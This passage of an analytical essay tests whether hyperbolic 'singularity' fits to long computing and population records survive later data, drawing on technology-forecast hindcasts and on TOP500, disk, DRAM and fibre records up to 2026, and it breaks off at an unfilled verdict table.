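
The last row comes from *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025), which derives hyperbolas from a model in which new things arise by combining existing ones. It fits population from the year 1000 onwards and forces the curve through the 2020 figure. Between the first row and the last, the final year of data moved 62 years later and the pole moved 57 years later, so the pole was 69 years away in 1958 and still 64 years away in 2020. The comparison is rough because the methods and the starting years of the data differ. But if the hyperbola were right, later fits should settle on one date,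 and a pole that moves almost as far as the final year of data is what one would expect if growth had stopped following the hyperbola.

The quoted margins don't account for the possibility that growth follows a different curve. A standard error of 0.6 years measures only how precisely the data fix the date if this curve is right. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) describes identifying the pole date as problematic, but it uses similar data, includes the years after 2000, smooths out the infinity at the pole, and arrives at 2030. This is more than 50 years earlier than 2084, and most of the difference probably comes from whether the formula allows growth to slow before the pole.

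Bellina and colleagues found similar instability when they fitted the rate at which milestones arrive in two historical lists. One has 27 events, from the formation of the Milky Way to the internet, and the other has 20, starting with the origin of life. Earlier analyses had put the pole at 2029 for the first list and 2027 for the second. The new fits put them at 2058, plus or minus 18 years, and 2016, plus or minus 3. The second date had already passed when the paper came out, which they attribute to the list ending in 1950. They conclude that the date depends strongly on the chosen endpoint.

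They also recalculated the first list in discrete steps, where each milestone changes the waiting time for the next. This puts the next two milestones in 2045 and 2065, and the calculation continues past the supposed pole without anything special happening there. They call the 2065 date purely speculative. Much else about the list is speculative too, since it counts the first flowering plants and the Renaissance as equal units. But the arithmetic holds for any quantity that changes in steps.

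Von Foerster and colleagues expected estimates of the pole's date to become more precise as it approached. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, and they put their own margin at about ten. (Bellina and colleagues misread the figures for Charlemagne and Napoleon as how many years ahead each would have placed the pole.) As a share of the time left, the margin shrinks slowly, from about a quarter for Charlemagne and Elizabeth to about a seventh for Napoleon and for their own 1960 estimate. These figures depend on the assumption that 2027 is the right date.

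### What early curvature can show

Gluzman and Sornette (2001), in *Classification of Possible Finite-Time Singularities by Functional Renormalization*, tried to predict from the early part of a series alone whether a pole lies ahead. They scale the quantity to start at 1 and describe the early data by 1 + a₁t + a₂t², where a₁ is the initial speed and a₂ is half the acceleration. A technique from theoretical physics turns these two numbers into a forecast. For a rising quantity, the simpler version of the method predicts a pole if a₂ exceeds 0.63a₁². It predicts a rise to a maximum and then a decline if a₂ is positive but below that threshold. A more general version, in which the exponent of the singularity can vary, lowers the threshold to 0.37a₁².

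Their example is the function 1/cos(t), which becomes infinite (has a pole) at t = 1.5708. The simpler version puts the pole at 1.5665, and adding more terms of the series brings the estimate closer. This accuracy is impressive, but the function has no noise and they knew that it had a pole. They left tests on real data for later work.

The method can be checked on a plain exponential, which has no pole and no maximum. Its early terms are 1 + rt + r²t²/2, so a₂ is exactly 0.5 times the square of a₁. The simpler version wrongly predicts that the exponential will peak at 3.8 times its starting level and then fall, and the general version wrongly predicts that it will become infinite after about two doubling times. For a hyperbola the ratio is (1 + |λ|)/2, which is 0.55 when |λ| is 0.1, so both versions put the hyperbola in the worked example in the same class as the exponential. An analyst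 could in principle use early curvature to distinguish 0.50 from 0.55, but would have to measure the acceleration of a noisy record to within a few per cent. For much more strongly curved hyperbolas, with |λ| near 1, the ratio is close to 1 and the method has a better chance of working.

### Whether a slowdown can count against the curve

Even if the pole date were well estimated, defenders of a hyperbola could still count both acceleration and slowdown as support, by treating any slowdown as an early change of regime. Nagy and colleagues explain the slowdown in world population growth this way in their extended abstract. They note that United Nations projections show the hyperbolic trend breaking down, mostly because of falling fertility, and that a change of regime looks inevitable long before 2026.

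Johansen and Sornette reason similarly about population growth, which peaked in 1970, some eighty years before their pole date. They interpret the peak as the rounding-off of the singularity and point out that eighty years is only about 4% of the two thousand they studied. For inflation, Sornette and colleagues report excellent agreement in Germany, Hungary, Peru and Bolivia. They suggest that the fits are poorer for Brazil, Israel and Nicaragua because a transition to a stationary regime had already contaminated the acceleration. Each explanation may be true, but good fits do little to support a theory that can accommodate poor ones just as easily.

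The weaker of two claims is that the trend must end before the pole. This is certainly true because nothing physical becomes infinite, so no measurement could contradict it. Nagy and colleagues mention two things that might stop the growth of computing: fundamental physical limits on computation and the cost of a chip factory, which according to Steve Jurvetson was doubling every three years. Either would stop exponential growth as well as hyperbolic growth.

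A hyperbola, unlike an exponential, supplies a deadline, but only for growth that stays on the curve. Growth that leaves the curve early can continue exponentially for decades after the pole date. Bellina and colleagues add that the pole is a poor guide to when growth will slow, because the real causes of a slowdown, such as scarce resources, do not appear in the equation that produces the pole. The date is calculated from how fast growth accelerated in the past, without accounting for constraints such as the cost of chip factories.

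The strong claim, which later data can refute, is that doubling times will keep shrinking at the fitted slope at least until some stated year. In the worked example, the doubling time is 2.1 years at the start and should be 1.7 years after five years, 1.4 after ten and 1.0 after fifteen. Between the tenth and fifteenth years the quantity should grow 18-fold, whereas the exponential would grow only 5.3-fold. If someone commits to the curve for fifteen years and then measures fivefold growth over those last five years, their forecast was wrong. A change of regime in the ninth year may explain the error, but the forecast included the claim that no such change would occur.

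The stated year should be late enough for the curves to have separated, but not so late that nearly everyone, including the people who fitted the hyperbola, already expects it to fail. Its failure would not be news by then. In the worked example, the useful period runs from about a third to about two-thirds of the way to the pole, when the hyperbola is 2 to 75 times as high as the exponential. If the pole is a century away, a third of the way is more than thirty years, although a fast-growing quantity would separate from its exponential sooner.

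Nagy and colleagues supplied most of what the strong claim needs. For each of the six series, they list the rate at which the doubling time falls and the estimated doubling times for 1900, 1950 and 2000, so anyone can extend the line. However, they did not say until what year they expected the line to hold. Nordhaus (2017) took a different approach in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* He built a growth model in which advances in information technology make economic growth rise sharply, and set out several tests of whether the economy is rapidly approaching that point. His singularity has no pole, but his tests, like a stated path of doubling times, let people look for signs of it before it happens.

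A failed forecast must also still count as failed after the curve is refitted. After a miss, one can always refit the hyperbola with a smaller |λ| and a later pole, and the new curve will fit the data that contradicted the old one quite well. That agreement is only in-sample fit. The refitted curve is a new forecast, which can be tested only after a new waiting period.

When a hyperbolic curve misses later data, we cannot tell from the miss why the curve failed. Growth that was hyperbolic until, say, 2005 could produce almost the same data as growth that was piecewise exponential all along. The difference does not matter to anyone using the curve to forecast the years after 2005.

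## What hindcasts show about the errors of technology forecasts

After ten years, the hyperbola in the worked example is only about twice as high as the exponential. Whether anyone could notice that difference depends on how far technology forecasts usually miss, which researchers measure with hindcasts. In 2011 Nagy and three colleagues said they were preparing a broad out-of-sample test of this kind. Three of the four published one in 2013 with a new co-author, Quan Bui, but they did not include the hyperbola.

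### Six formulas for the cost of 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected yearly unit costs for 62 technologies, from beer and aluminium to transistors and DRAM (the main memory chips in computers). They used every series they could find with at least ten unbroken years of both cost and production figures. The longest covers 39 years.

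They compared six formulas, each of which predicts the logarithm of cost from different information.

| Formula | What it uses to predict cost |
|---|---|
| Moore | the date |
| Wright | all units produced so far |
| Lagged Wright | all units produced up to the previous year |
| Goddard | units produced this year |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | units produced this year, and all units produced before it |
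| Nordhaus | the date, and all units produced so far |

Moore's law here means that cost falls exponentially, by some constant percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

None of the six laws has a rate of progress that rises with the date alone. Wright's law would give accelerating progress if production accelerated, but in almost every series cumulative production grew roughly exponentially. Wright's law and Moore's law then make the same forecast, as Devendra Sahal had pointed out earlier. For example, if cost falls exponentially at a rate of 0.1 a year and cumulative production grows at 0.2, cost is inversely proportional to the square root of cumulative production. The hindcasts therefore provide little evidence about whether time or experience drives progress,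 and they do not test hyperbolic growth.

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) cites the superexponential computing records as a sign that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over fifty years or less. Every series in the 2013 contest is shorter than that, so the contest would have been a poor test of a hyperbola.

For each series, the group fitted each formula to the data up to each possible cut-off year and forecast every later year. They measured error as the size of the base-10 logarithm of actual cost over predicted cost, so predicting double the true cost counts as much as predicting half. The square root of this error started between 0.16 and 0.19 and grew by roughly 0.025 for each additional year ahead. A typical forecast was therefore off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty.

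Wright's law made the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law just behind. Goddard's formula was worse at short horizons, and Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's was worse at long ones, which Nagy and colleagues attribute to its additional constant. But the differences between formulas were only about a tenth as large as the differences between technologies, such as beer and DRAM.

The Nordhaus formula fitted past data well, but its errors on later data were so large and erratic that the group dropped it from the ranking. When production grows exponentially, the date and cumulative production rise together, so many combinations of the formula's two constants fit the past about equally well. The same happens with |λ| and the pole date of a hyperbola.

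### Progress as a random walk

An ordinary regression assumes that costs scatter around a fixed line. If a factory has an unusually good year, the forecast for the next year is still on the line, as though the improvement would be lost. Farmer and Lafond instead treated progress as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change and is negative for an improving technology. The shocks are random, with standard deviation K, and they accumulate, so a breakthrough that halves the cost of a chip also halves all later costs.

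To forecast τ years ahead, they started from the latest cost and added τ times the average of the last m yearly changes. That average depends only on the first and last values in the window, because everything in between cancels. The forecast can then go wrong for two reasons. Future shocks add K² to the variance every year, which comes to K²τ. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, with variance K²/m, and the forecaster repeats the same mistake for τ years, which adds K²τ²/m. Together:

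variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

With few past data, the second term soon dominates. If K is 0.3 (shocks of about 30% a year) and the horizon is ten years, the standard error is a factor of 3 with thirty past changes and a factor of 5 with five. If the forecaster also has to estimate K from the same data, the expected squared error relative to the estimated K² rises by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 for five past changes and 1.07 for thirty.

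Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, many of them also in the 2013 contest. They made 6,391 forecasts, each based on five past changes and looking up to twenty years ahead. The squared errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. One explanation is that shocks persist, so good years tend to follow good years. They therefore let each year's change include a fraction θ of the previous year's shock. With θ = 0.63, the model matched the size and distribution of the errors.

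Farmer and Lafond had picked 0.63 because it matched, so part of this agreement is in-sample. When they estimated θ from the individual series, a weighted average came to only 0.25, and the forecast errors were larger than that value predicts. The series are too short to measure θ well, which may account for the difference. The value 0.63 may also make up for something the model leaves out, and Farmer and Lafond think a single θ for all technologies is probably wrong. Still, one adjustable number reproduced the errors at twenty different horizons, when it could easily have failed to.

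Their forecast for solar panel prices has wide error margins. Prices had fallen by about 10% a year over 33 years, with K = 0.15. Extending that trend from 2013 to 2030 gives a price about 80% lower. When the model includes correlated shocks, the standard error is a factor of 2.8, and they put the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%.

Two of their results are mild evidence against acceleration as a general feature of technologies. First, forecasts improved as the window lengthened from four past changes to sixteen, as one would expect if the drift were constant. Under strong acceleration, the older changes would pull the estimated drift below the current rate, and lengthening the window would eventually make forecasts worse. Second, at horizons beyond eleven years, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast, whereas acceleration would make them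 fall faster. This evidence hardly applies to computing, since only four of the 53 series (transistors, DRAM, hard disks and laser diodes) are hardware and most of the others are chemicals.

The sample also favours technologies that succeeded. Farmer and Lafond wanted to study technologies that improve, so they started with 66 and removed 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. These included crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. But a forecaster in 1970 could not have known which ones to remove, and products that disappeared after a few years left too little data to include. The measured errors are therefore probably smaller than those of someone who does not yet know whether a technology will improve or survive.

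The 2011 fits assume correlated errors that fade with time, so the record keeps returning to the fitted curve. In a random walk, nothing pulls the record back, and one with constant drift can wander into a shape that looks like acceleration. The 2011 method allows for some of this, because the two models are nearly the same if the errors fade slowly enough. But a researcher who assumes fading errors will usually be more confident that a bend is real than one who assumes a random walk.

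### Records that advance in steps

In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) used data that look more like the long computing records. For each of 25 technologies in lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries, they recorded the best performance of any product on sale each year. Each series stays flat until somebody sells a better product, then jumps.

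Their own model, Step And Wait, forecasts the size of the next jump and the time until it happens. They compared it with eight other models, including an exponential representing both Moore's law and Kryder's law (the rule that hard disk storage density doubles about every 13 months), several S-shaped curves, which level off, and a naive forecast of no change in performance. They held out the last five years of each series.

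The exponential had a median error of 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 1.6, compared with 0.24 for the naive forecast and 0.20 for Step And Wait. When the models could also use facts such as the year a technology was introduced and the number of its competitors, the exponential's error fell to 0.30 and Step And Wait's to 0.13.

A forecast of no progress beat Moore's law because much of the sample consists of slow technologies. The estimated wait between improvements was about twenty years for incandescent lamps and ten for arc lamps, so "no change" is exactly right for them in most five-year periods. For magnetic storage the wait was fifteen months. The result is a reason not to apply an exponential to every technology, but it doesn't suggest that computing records rarely improve. The test was also weaker than the 2013 one, because Sood and colleagues had designed the winning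 model themselves and tested it from only one cut-off date per technology.

Five years is too short a time to judge a hyperbolic fit. In the worked example, the hyperbola is ahead of the exponential by 0.16 on the logarithmic scale after five years, which is less than the median error of Step And Wait without the extra facts.

One of their findings gives some support to the piecewise exponential account of the long computing records, in which faster-improving technologies replace slower ones. Technologies introduced later tended to improve faster, as that account requires, and the growth rates rose roughly exponentially with calendar time, with a correlation above 0.6. The evidence is indirect, because the sample compares technologies as different as laser printers and light bulbs rather than successive kinds of computer. But it comes from outside the records to which Nagy and colleagues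 fitted the piecewise exponential.

### From many technologies to one series

Later studies mostly confirm that the simple formulas give similar forecasts. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Wright's law is again only slightly more accurate than Moore's law, and the two usually err in the same direction by a similar amount. Agreement between them is therefore weak evidence that a forecast is right.

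*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, describes a hindcast on computing hardware. Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to the transistor counts of processors from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the next four years. All the actual counts fell inside their prediction intervals. The exponential passed this test, but the hyperbola in the worked example would very likely have passed too, because it would differ from the exponential by only 10% over four years.

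The same review covers a 2021 comparison of expert forecasts and statistical models for six energy technologies. Every method tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred. Farmer and Lafond found that long-range forecasts had a slight bias toward predicting faster reductions than occurred. Whether extrapolation appears to underestimate or overestimate progress evidently depends on which technologies and years a researcher includes.

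Even if exponential forecasts turn out to be unbiased on average across fifty technologies, some of those technologies may have sped up and others slowed down, with the errors cancelling. Computing speed could be among those that sped up, and the average would look the same. Pooling many series is a sensible way to learn how large forecast errors tend to be, but only later data on a particular series can show what curve it follows.

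### How long a test of the hyperbola takes

The error formula can, however, give the number of years of such data a test needs. The worked example has a pole thirty years away and a starting growth rate of one third per year. A yearly noise of K = 0.3 is a reasonable guess, since Farmer and Lafond measured 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for DRAM. The calculation also assumes that the forecaster has thirty past changes.

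The next table shows the gap between the hyperbola and the exponential, divided by the standard error of the forecast. It also shows the probability of picking the wrong curve by choosing whichever lies closer to the measured value on a logarithmic scale. The last two columns repeat the calculation with Farmer and Lafond's correlated shocks, using θ = 0.63.

| Years ahead | Gap in standard errors | Chance of picking the wrong curve | Gap, correlated shocks | Chance of picking the wrong curve, correlated shocks |
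|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 37% | 0.5 | 40% |
| 15 | 1.4 | 25% | 1.0 | 31% |
| 20 | 2.5 | 11% | 1.8 | 18% |

After ten years, the test is only slightly better than chance. After twenty, it is fairly reliable, but with correlated shocks the curve closer to the data is still the wrong one almost one time in five. With noise, the test becomes useful only after the halfway point to the pole, rather than a third of the way there, as it seemed without noise. A more distant pole makes the wait much longer. With independent shocks, the gap between the curves reaches two standard errors after about 18 years in this example, but takes about 33 years if the pole is sixty years away and the starting rate is the same.

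A researcher with a comparable measurement for every year can get stronger evidence by using all the measurements, not just the last one. A hyperbola predicts small excesses over the exponential at first and large ones later, and random shocks seldom produce that pattern. If the shocks are independent, the evidence amounts to about 0.8 standard errors after ten years, 1.8 after fifteen and 3.6 after twenty. Record series can rarely be used this way because they have gaps.

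In another respect the table is too optimistic. Its figures depend on thirty past changes measuring the current growth rate without bias, which they would not do if growth was hyperbolic. The last five changes come much closer to the current rate, but using only those makes the estimate so noisy that the same gaps shrink to 0.4, 0.8 and 1.4 standard errors, even before allowing for the difficulty of estimating K from five numbers. The table also leaves out the uncertainty in the hyperbola's own constants.

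The comparisons above are with an exponential, which is easier to distinguish from a hyperbola than a double exponential is. A double exponential that starts with the same growth rate and acceleration as the hyperbola is still within 0.9 standard errors of it after twenty years, even with independent shocks. Choosing whichever of these two curves is closer to the later data would be wrong about one time in three.

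## Later records of speed, storage and transmission

Koh and Magee published their data in 2006, and the roughly twenty years of measurements since then are about the minimum needed to tell a hyperbola from an exponential. Besides MIPS per dollar, the 2011 fits cover five measures: raw speed in MIPS, storage per unit of volume, storage per dollar, transmission, and transmission adjusted for cost.

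On a hyperbola, the doubling time keeps falling until the pole, the date at which the curve goes to infinity. If speed, storage or transmission took longer to double after 2006 than before, the hyperbola fitted to it was wrong about those years, whatever its constants. Checking whether the doubling time fell is a cruder test than comparing predicted and measured levels, but it works even when the later measurements use a different unit, as long as measurements in the two units would have grown at similar rates.

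### Clock speed and the end of MIPS

A processor carries out its instructions in step with an internal clock, and for decades the easiest way to run more of them per second was to make the clock tick faster. Clock speeds rose from about 5 million ticks per second in the IBM PC of 1981 to about 2 billion in 2000, a doubling every 2.2 years.

As transistors shrank, they needed less power, so manufacturers could speed up the clock without overheating the chip. This relationship, known as Dennard scaling, broke down between about 2005 and 2007, according to The Next Platform (2019), because very small transistors leak current, which heats the chip. Few processors now run much above 3.5 billion ticks per second. LineShine, the Chinese machine that became the world's fastest listed supercomputer in 2026, runs at 1.55 billion.

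Rieber dates the end of exponential growth in clock speed to 2004, and also found that actual speeds fell well short of those forecast in *The Singularity Is Near*. The book's clock speed chart took its values for 2001 to 2016 from a 2002 industry roadmap.

Clock speed was not one of the six fitted measures, but once it stopped growing, computers got faster mainly by having more cores on each chip. Doubling the clock speed makes almost any program run twice as fast, while doubling the number of cores helps only programs that can divide their work between them.

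MIPS became less useful as processors changed. Instructions have always varied in how much work they do, and some modern chips can multiply whole blocks of numbers with a single instruction. If one such instruction replaces a thousand simple ones, the chip may do more work per second and still have a lower MIPS rating. FLOP/s avoids this problem because it counts arithmetic operations rather than instructions.

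### Supercomputers since 1993

The best later series for raw speed is the TOP500, a list of the 500 fastest supercomputers that has come out twice a year since 1993. It ranks them by their speed on Linpack, a benchmark in which each machine solves a large system of linear equations using 64-bit numbers. In *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, the list's editors, Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015), explain that they insisted on measured speeds because manufacturers' estimates were often outlandish and were sometimes for machines that did not exist.

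Until 2008, speeds on the TOP500 list of supercomputers grew by a factor of 1.91 a year, doubling about every 13 months. After that, the speed of the slowest machine on the list grew by a factor of only 1.55 a year, doubling every 19 months. Growth in the average speed of all 500 machines slowed in a similar way from 2013.

To find the cause of the slowdown, Strohmaier and colleagues looked at newly installed machines that used ordinary processors. Speed per processor chip grew by a steady factor of 1.45 a year, while the number of chips per machine grew by a factor of 1.29 a year before 2008 and only 1.07 afterwards. Multiplying the two rates gives 1.87 and 1.55, close to the growth of the list in each period. The chips were improving exponentially, and supercomputers grew faster than their chips because buyers kept ordering machines with more of them.

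The Next Platform reports that Erich Strohmaier later attributed the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling. Commercial buyers, who own many of the slower machines on the list, responded first, delaying purchases or buying smaller computers when new ones offered less extra speed for the money. Government laboratories have steady budgets, so they could save for an extra year or two and buy a larger machine, which hid the problem at the top of the list until about 2013. This account fits the order in which the two slowdowns appeared, but other causes are possible.

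Strohmaier described the growth rates on both sides of the 2008 break as very stable. Growth was therefore not visibly accelerating even before the slowdown, as it would on a hyperbola. In the worked example with a pole thirty years away, the doubling time halves in fifteen years, whereas at the bottom of the TOP500 the doubling time stayed about the same for fifteen years and then rose. A piecewise exponential describes this well, but growth is slower in the second piece, while in the long historical records it sped up.

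The TOP500 lists extend the comparison to November 2026. *TOP500 and Accidental Benchmarking* (Strohmaier, 2021) reports that in June 1993 the fastest machine on the list ran at 59.7 gigaflop/s (billions of FLOP/s), the slowest at 0.42 gigaflop/s, and all 500 together at 1.17 teraflop/s (trillions). The total was 250 petaflop/s at the end of 2013 (a petaflop/s is 10^15 FLOP/s), according to eWeek's *China's Tianhe-2 Still World's Fastest Supercomputer* (2014). In the November 2026 list, the fastest machine is LineShine, at 2.198 exaflop/s (an exaflop/s is 10^18 FLOP/s) (TOP500, 2026). The slowest runs at 2.857 petaflop/s and the total is 19.57 exaflop/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers* (2026).

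The table shows the doubling times, in years, that follow from these figures and the lists in between.

| Period | First machine | All 500 together | Last machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 to 2013 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 until 2008, then 1.6 until 2015 |
| 2013 to 2021 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.9 (from 2015) |
| 2021 to 2026 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 6.0 |

All three series double more slowly now than they did before 2008, though growth in the total has sped up a little since 2021. The total grew most slowly in the three years from around June 2018, when TOP500 (2018) reported a total of 1.21 exaflop/s. At that rate, it would double every 2.5 years. The faster growth since then came mainly from a few very large machines. The five that exceed one exaflop/s account for nearly two fifths of the total, while the speed needed to get onto the list has hardly grown.

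If the speed of the fastest supercomputer had kept growing at its 1993–2013 rate, without accelerating, it would have risen about 5,500-fold between June 2013 and June 2026. It rose 65-fold, which is lower by a factor of 85. With the yearly noise assumed in the worked example (K = 0.3) and twenty past changes, the shortfall is 3.2 standard errors, or 2.3 if shocks are correlated. A hyperbola that matched growth up to 2013 would have missed by more. However, the record for a single supercomputer is probably noisier than the price of a chip, so the shortfall may be fewer standard errors than this.

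Splitting the series at 2013 also makes the slowdown look as large as possible, because the slowdown at the top of the list became visible around then. A fairer split uses a date before the end of the 2011 data. ASCI White led the list in November 2001 with 7.2 teraflop/s, and the Earth Simulator led it a year later with 35.9. If the early period ends with ASCI White, the doubling time rises from 1.22 years before the split to 1.35 years after it. If it ends with the Earth Simulator, the doubling time rises from 1.0 to 1.5 years. Growth slows in both cases, but the size of the slowdown depends heavily on one exceptional machine.

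According to HPCwire's *ISC 2024 Takeaways* (2024), Strohmaier said that gains had been slowing since 2017 and that nobody should expect a ten-exaflop machine by 2030. Such a machine would have appeared around the beginning of 2022 at the 1993–2013 rate, and would appear in about 2031 at the rate since 2013.

Electricity use makes it harder to compensate for slower chips by buying more of them. *TOP500 Meanderings* (Feldman, 2017) shows the largest power draw on the TOP500 list rising from about 2 megawatts in 2007 to 17.8 in 2017 (the article prints kilowatts by mistake). LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts. Once a machine uses all the power its building can supply, the owner has to build a bigger facility or wait for more efficient hardware.

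### What the supercomputer lists count

Like the older records of raw speed, the TOP500 partly reflects how much hardware buyers put into one machine. The first leader was a CM-5 with 1,024 processors at Los Alamos (Dongarra, 2026, *Growing Up at Argonne National Laboratory*). LineShine is about 37 million times as fast and has 13,789,440 cores, with 304 on each chip. It has 13,500 times as many cores as the CM-5 had processors, and each core is 2,700 times as fast as one of those processors. If each chip counts as one processor instead, LineShine has only 44 times as many, each 830,000 times as fast. The share of progress attributed to building a bigger machine therefore depends heavily on what counts as a processor.

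Koh and Magee's table included a 2001 AlphaServer whose name ended in "3024", apparently the number of its processors. Nagy and colleagues left this entry out, but only because its figures were wrong. Linpack provides a workable definition of one computer, since all the parts have to work together on a single problem, but it sets no upper limit on size. The average machine on the June 2026 list had 305,404 cores, up from 270,522 six months earlier, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026).

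Records that measure speed in 64-bit arithmetic may also understate recent progress. Many newer programs, especially in machine learning, can use shorter, less precise numbers, and chip designers have concentrated on arithmetic with such numbers. In Dongarra's comparison of Nvidia processors, peak 64-bit speed fell from 67 teraflop/s in the 2022 generation to 33 in the 2026 generation, while peak 16-bit speed rose from 989 to 4,000.

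Four-fold growth in four years would still not bring back the old doubling time, since it is a doubling every two years. A second benchmark, HPL-MxP, lets supercomputers do most of a Linpack-like calculation with low-precision numbers and then correct the answer to 64-bit accuracy. The best result rose from 2.0 exaflop/s in June 2021 to 16.7 exaflop/s in June 2026, a doubling every 1.6 years. This series covers only five years, so we can't tell from it whether progress on such calculations was faster or slower before.

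Linpack probably overstates progress for some scientific work. It deals with dense equations, in which nearly every variable affects every other. Simulations of the climate or of combustion usually involve sparse equations, in which most coefficients are zero and moving data takes more time than arithmetic. LineShine is five times as fast on Linpack as Fugaku, the Japanese machine that led the list in 2021, but only 1.4 times as fast on HPCG, a benchmark based on sparse equations.

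This mismatch seems to have mattered less in earlier years. Strohmaier and colleagues compared the list's leaders with winners of the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for scientific computing, from 1993 to 2014. The leaders' Linpack speeds grew by a factor of 1.89 a year, and the winning applications' speeds grew by a factor of 1.85. Jack Dongarra, one of the editors who made that comparison, now says that Linpack speed no longer correlates strongly with the speed of real applications. Replacing Linpack with a sparse benchmark would probably make the recent slowdown look worse.

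The list also depends on owners reporting their machines. LineShine first appeared on it in June 2026, in first place, and accounts for more than half of the increase in the total over the preceding six months. If it was running earlier, the record is dated too late. Other large machines may be missing altogether.

The list's biggest gap in recent years has been AI data centres, which seldom appear on it. Until 2012, about 190 machines were new on each list, but in November 2026 only 27 were, the fewest ever. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that the organisers attribute this to AI companies buying up memory and other scarce components, and deny that technical progress has slowed. They may be right about 2026, and if so, the latest lists are a poor guide to the fastest computer anyone could build. But the recent shortage can't explain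 a slowdown that began in 2008 at the bottom of the list and in 2013 for the list as a whole.

### Disks, flash and memory chips

Information per dollar has a later series in the same unit. Rieber combined Koh and Magee's disk prices with newer ones and adjusted them for inflation. The cost of a gigabyte fell exponentially for about thirty years. Then, in October 2011, floods in Thailand destroyed some hard disk factories. Prices rose for a while and were still comparatively flat in 2014.

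Companies that had counted on continued exponential decline in storage prices, including the backup service Backblaze, struggled to offer storage at the prices they had planned. Had they relied on a hyperbolic fit, they would have expected even cheaper disks. But the floods could have interrupted any trend, so they are hardly evidence about the long-run shape of progress, and the period after them is more informative.

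If errors fade with time, as the 2011 fits assume, then once the factories were working again, prices should have fallen unusually fast until they returned to the curve. If prices follow a random walk with drift, they should have resumed their old rate of decline from the higher level. By 2014 neither had clearly happened. Either might have happened later, as manufacturers rebuilt capacity, so the price series would have to run well past 2014 to distinguish between them. Testing the hyperbola at all would also require a longer series, because 2014 is only eight years after the original data end.

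The thirty years before the floods are a little more useful. Disk prices fell exponentially at a steady rate, so information per dollar had a roughly constant doubling time for as long as disks set the record. This fits the idea that the long record accelerated because faster-improving devices replaced slower ones, as disks replaced tape and punch cards. The support is weak because the data that Nagy and colleagues fitted already included most of those thirty years.

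The 2011 data on storage devices did not include flash memory, which stores data on chips with no moving parts. Under the rule for a record series, flash belongs in the series as soon as it beats the devices already there. It does not change the cost record while disks remain cheaper per gigabyte. It can set the record for information per unit of volume much sooner, because manufacturers can stack its storage cells in many layers inside a small chip.

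An analyst might therefore report a slowdown in storage density using disks alone, but an acceleration after including flash. The rule favours including flash, but the analyst must also decide whether to measure the bare chip or the finished drive with its casing and electronics. This choice can change the density severalfold, so it should be made before looking at the result. Published disk densities are also insufficient, because disk makers usually give bits per unit of area, which leaves out how many disks fit into a drive.

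Price improvements also slowed for DRAM and SRAM, two kinds of memory chip that were not in the original data. Rieber found that DRAM capacity per dollar grew almost exactly exponentially for many years and then grew more slowly. SRAM, the faster, more expensive memory that processors use for data they need immediately, became cheaper very quickly between 1980 and 1990 and more slowly after that.

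The slowdown in DRAM is clearest in figures that Rieber quotes from John Hennessy and David Patterson's textbook on computer architecture. For twenty years, DRAM chip capacity quadrupled every three years, a doubling time of 1.5 years. From 1998 it doubled every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once. The doubling time therefore lengthened from 1.5 years to two and then four, whereas in hyperbolic growth it would shorten.

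These figures measure capacity per chip, so price shocks cannot explain the slowdown, which the textbook attributes to manufacturing difficulties. Progress in a central computing technology can therefore slow for more than a decade while other records keep rising. The figures don't directly test the 2011 storage fits, because DRAM loses its contents when the power goes off and serves a different purpose from disk or tape. Prices from 2026 would be a poor way to extend any of the memory series, because the shortage caused by AI companies affects them much as the floods affected disk prices.

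### Cables and optical fibre

Transmission in kilobits per second would be the most interesting measure to test, because it was the only one for which the hyperbola had a better BIC score than the piecewise exponential. A test needs later capacities that are comparable with the earlier ones, and it is not obvious which capacity figure to use for optical cables.

An optical fibre can carry many colours of light, each with its own stream of data. Engineers can add capacity by using more colours, building several separate light paths into a fibre, or putting more fibres in a cable, much as they add cores to a supercomputer. A record for a single path rises only when engineers send more data down that path, while a record for a whole cable also rises when they add fibres. Using single-path records for the early decades and whole-cable records for the later ones would create an acceleration through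 the change in definition.

Researchers can demonstrate a very high capacity over a short length of experimental fibre years before anyone can buy such a system, and sometimes nobody ever sells one. A series that switches from commercial cables to laboratory records therefore gains several years of progress at once. Either kind of data would allow a fair test if the analyst used the same kind before and after 2006.

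The measure that includes cost is harder to extend with later data. A laboratory demonstration has no market price, and the price of an undersea cable may include ships, landing stations and signal amplifiers. An analyst would need to know which of these the older prices covered.

The unit itself is also in some doubt. Nagy and colleagues define it as kilobits per second divided by the product of kilometres and dollars. Suppose two cables use the same technology and have the same capacity and cost per kilometre, but one is ten times as long. Its length and total cost are both ten times greater, so its score is a hundred times lower. Dividing capacity by the cost of one kilometre would give both cables the same score. Anyone extending the series has to check how Koh and Magee treated length, because longer cables could otherwise look like technical decline.

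### Verdicts on the five measures

The table gives the verdict on each measure and includes DRAM as a related series. For the three measures marked open, the "later series" column lists the data needed for a test.

| Measure | Last year fitted | Later series | Doubling time before and after | Same unit? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
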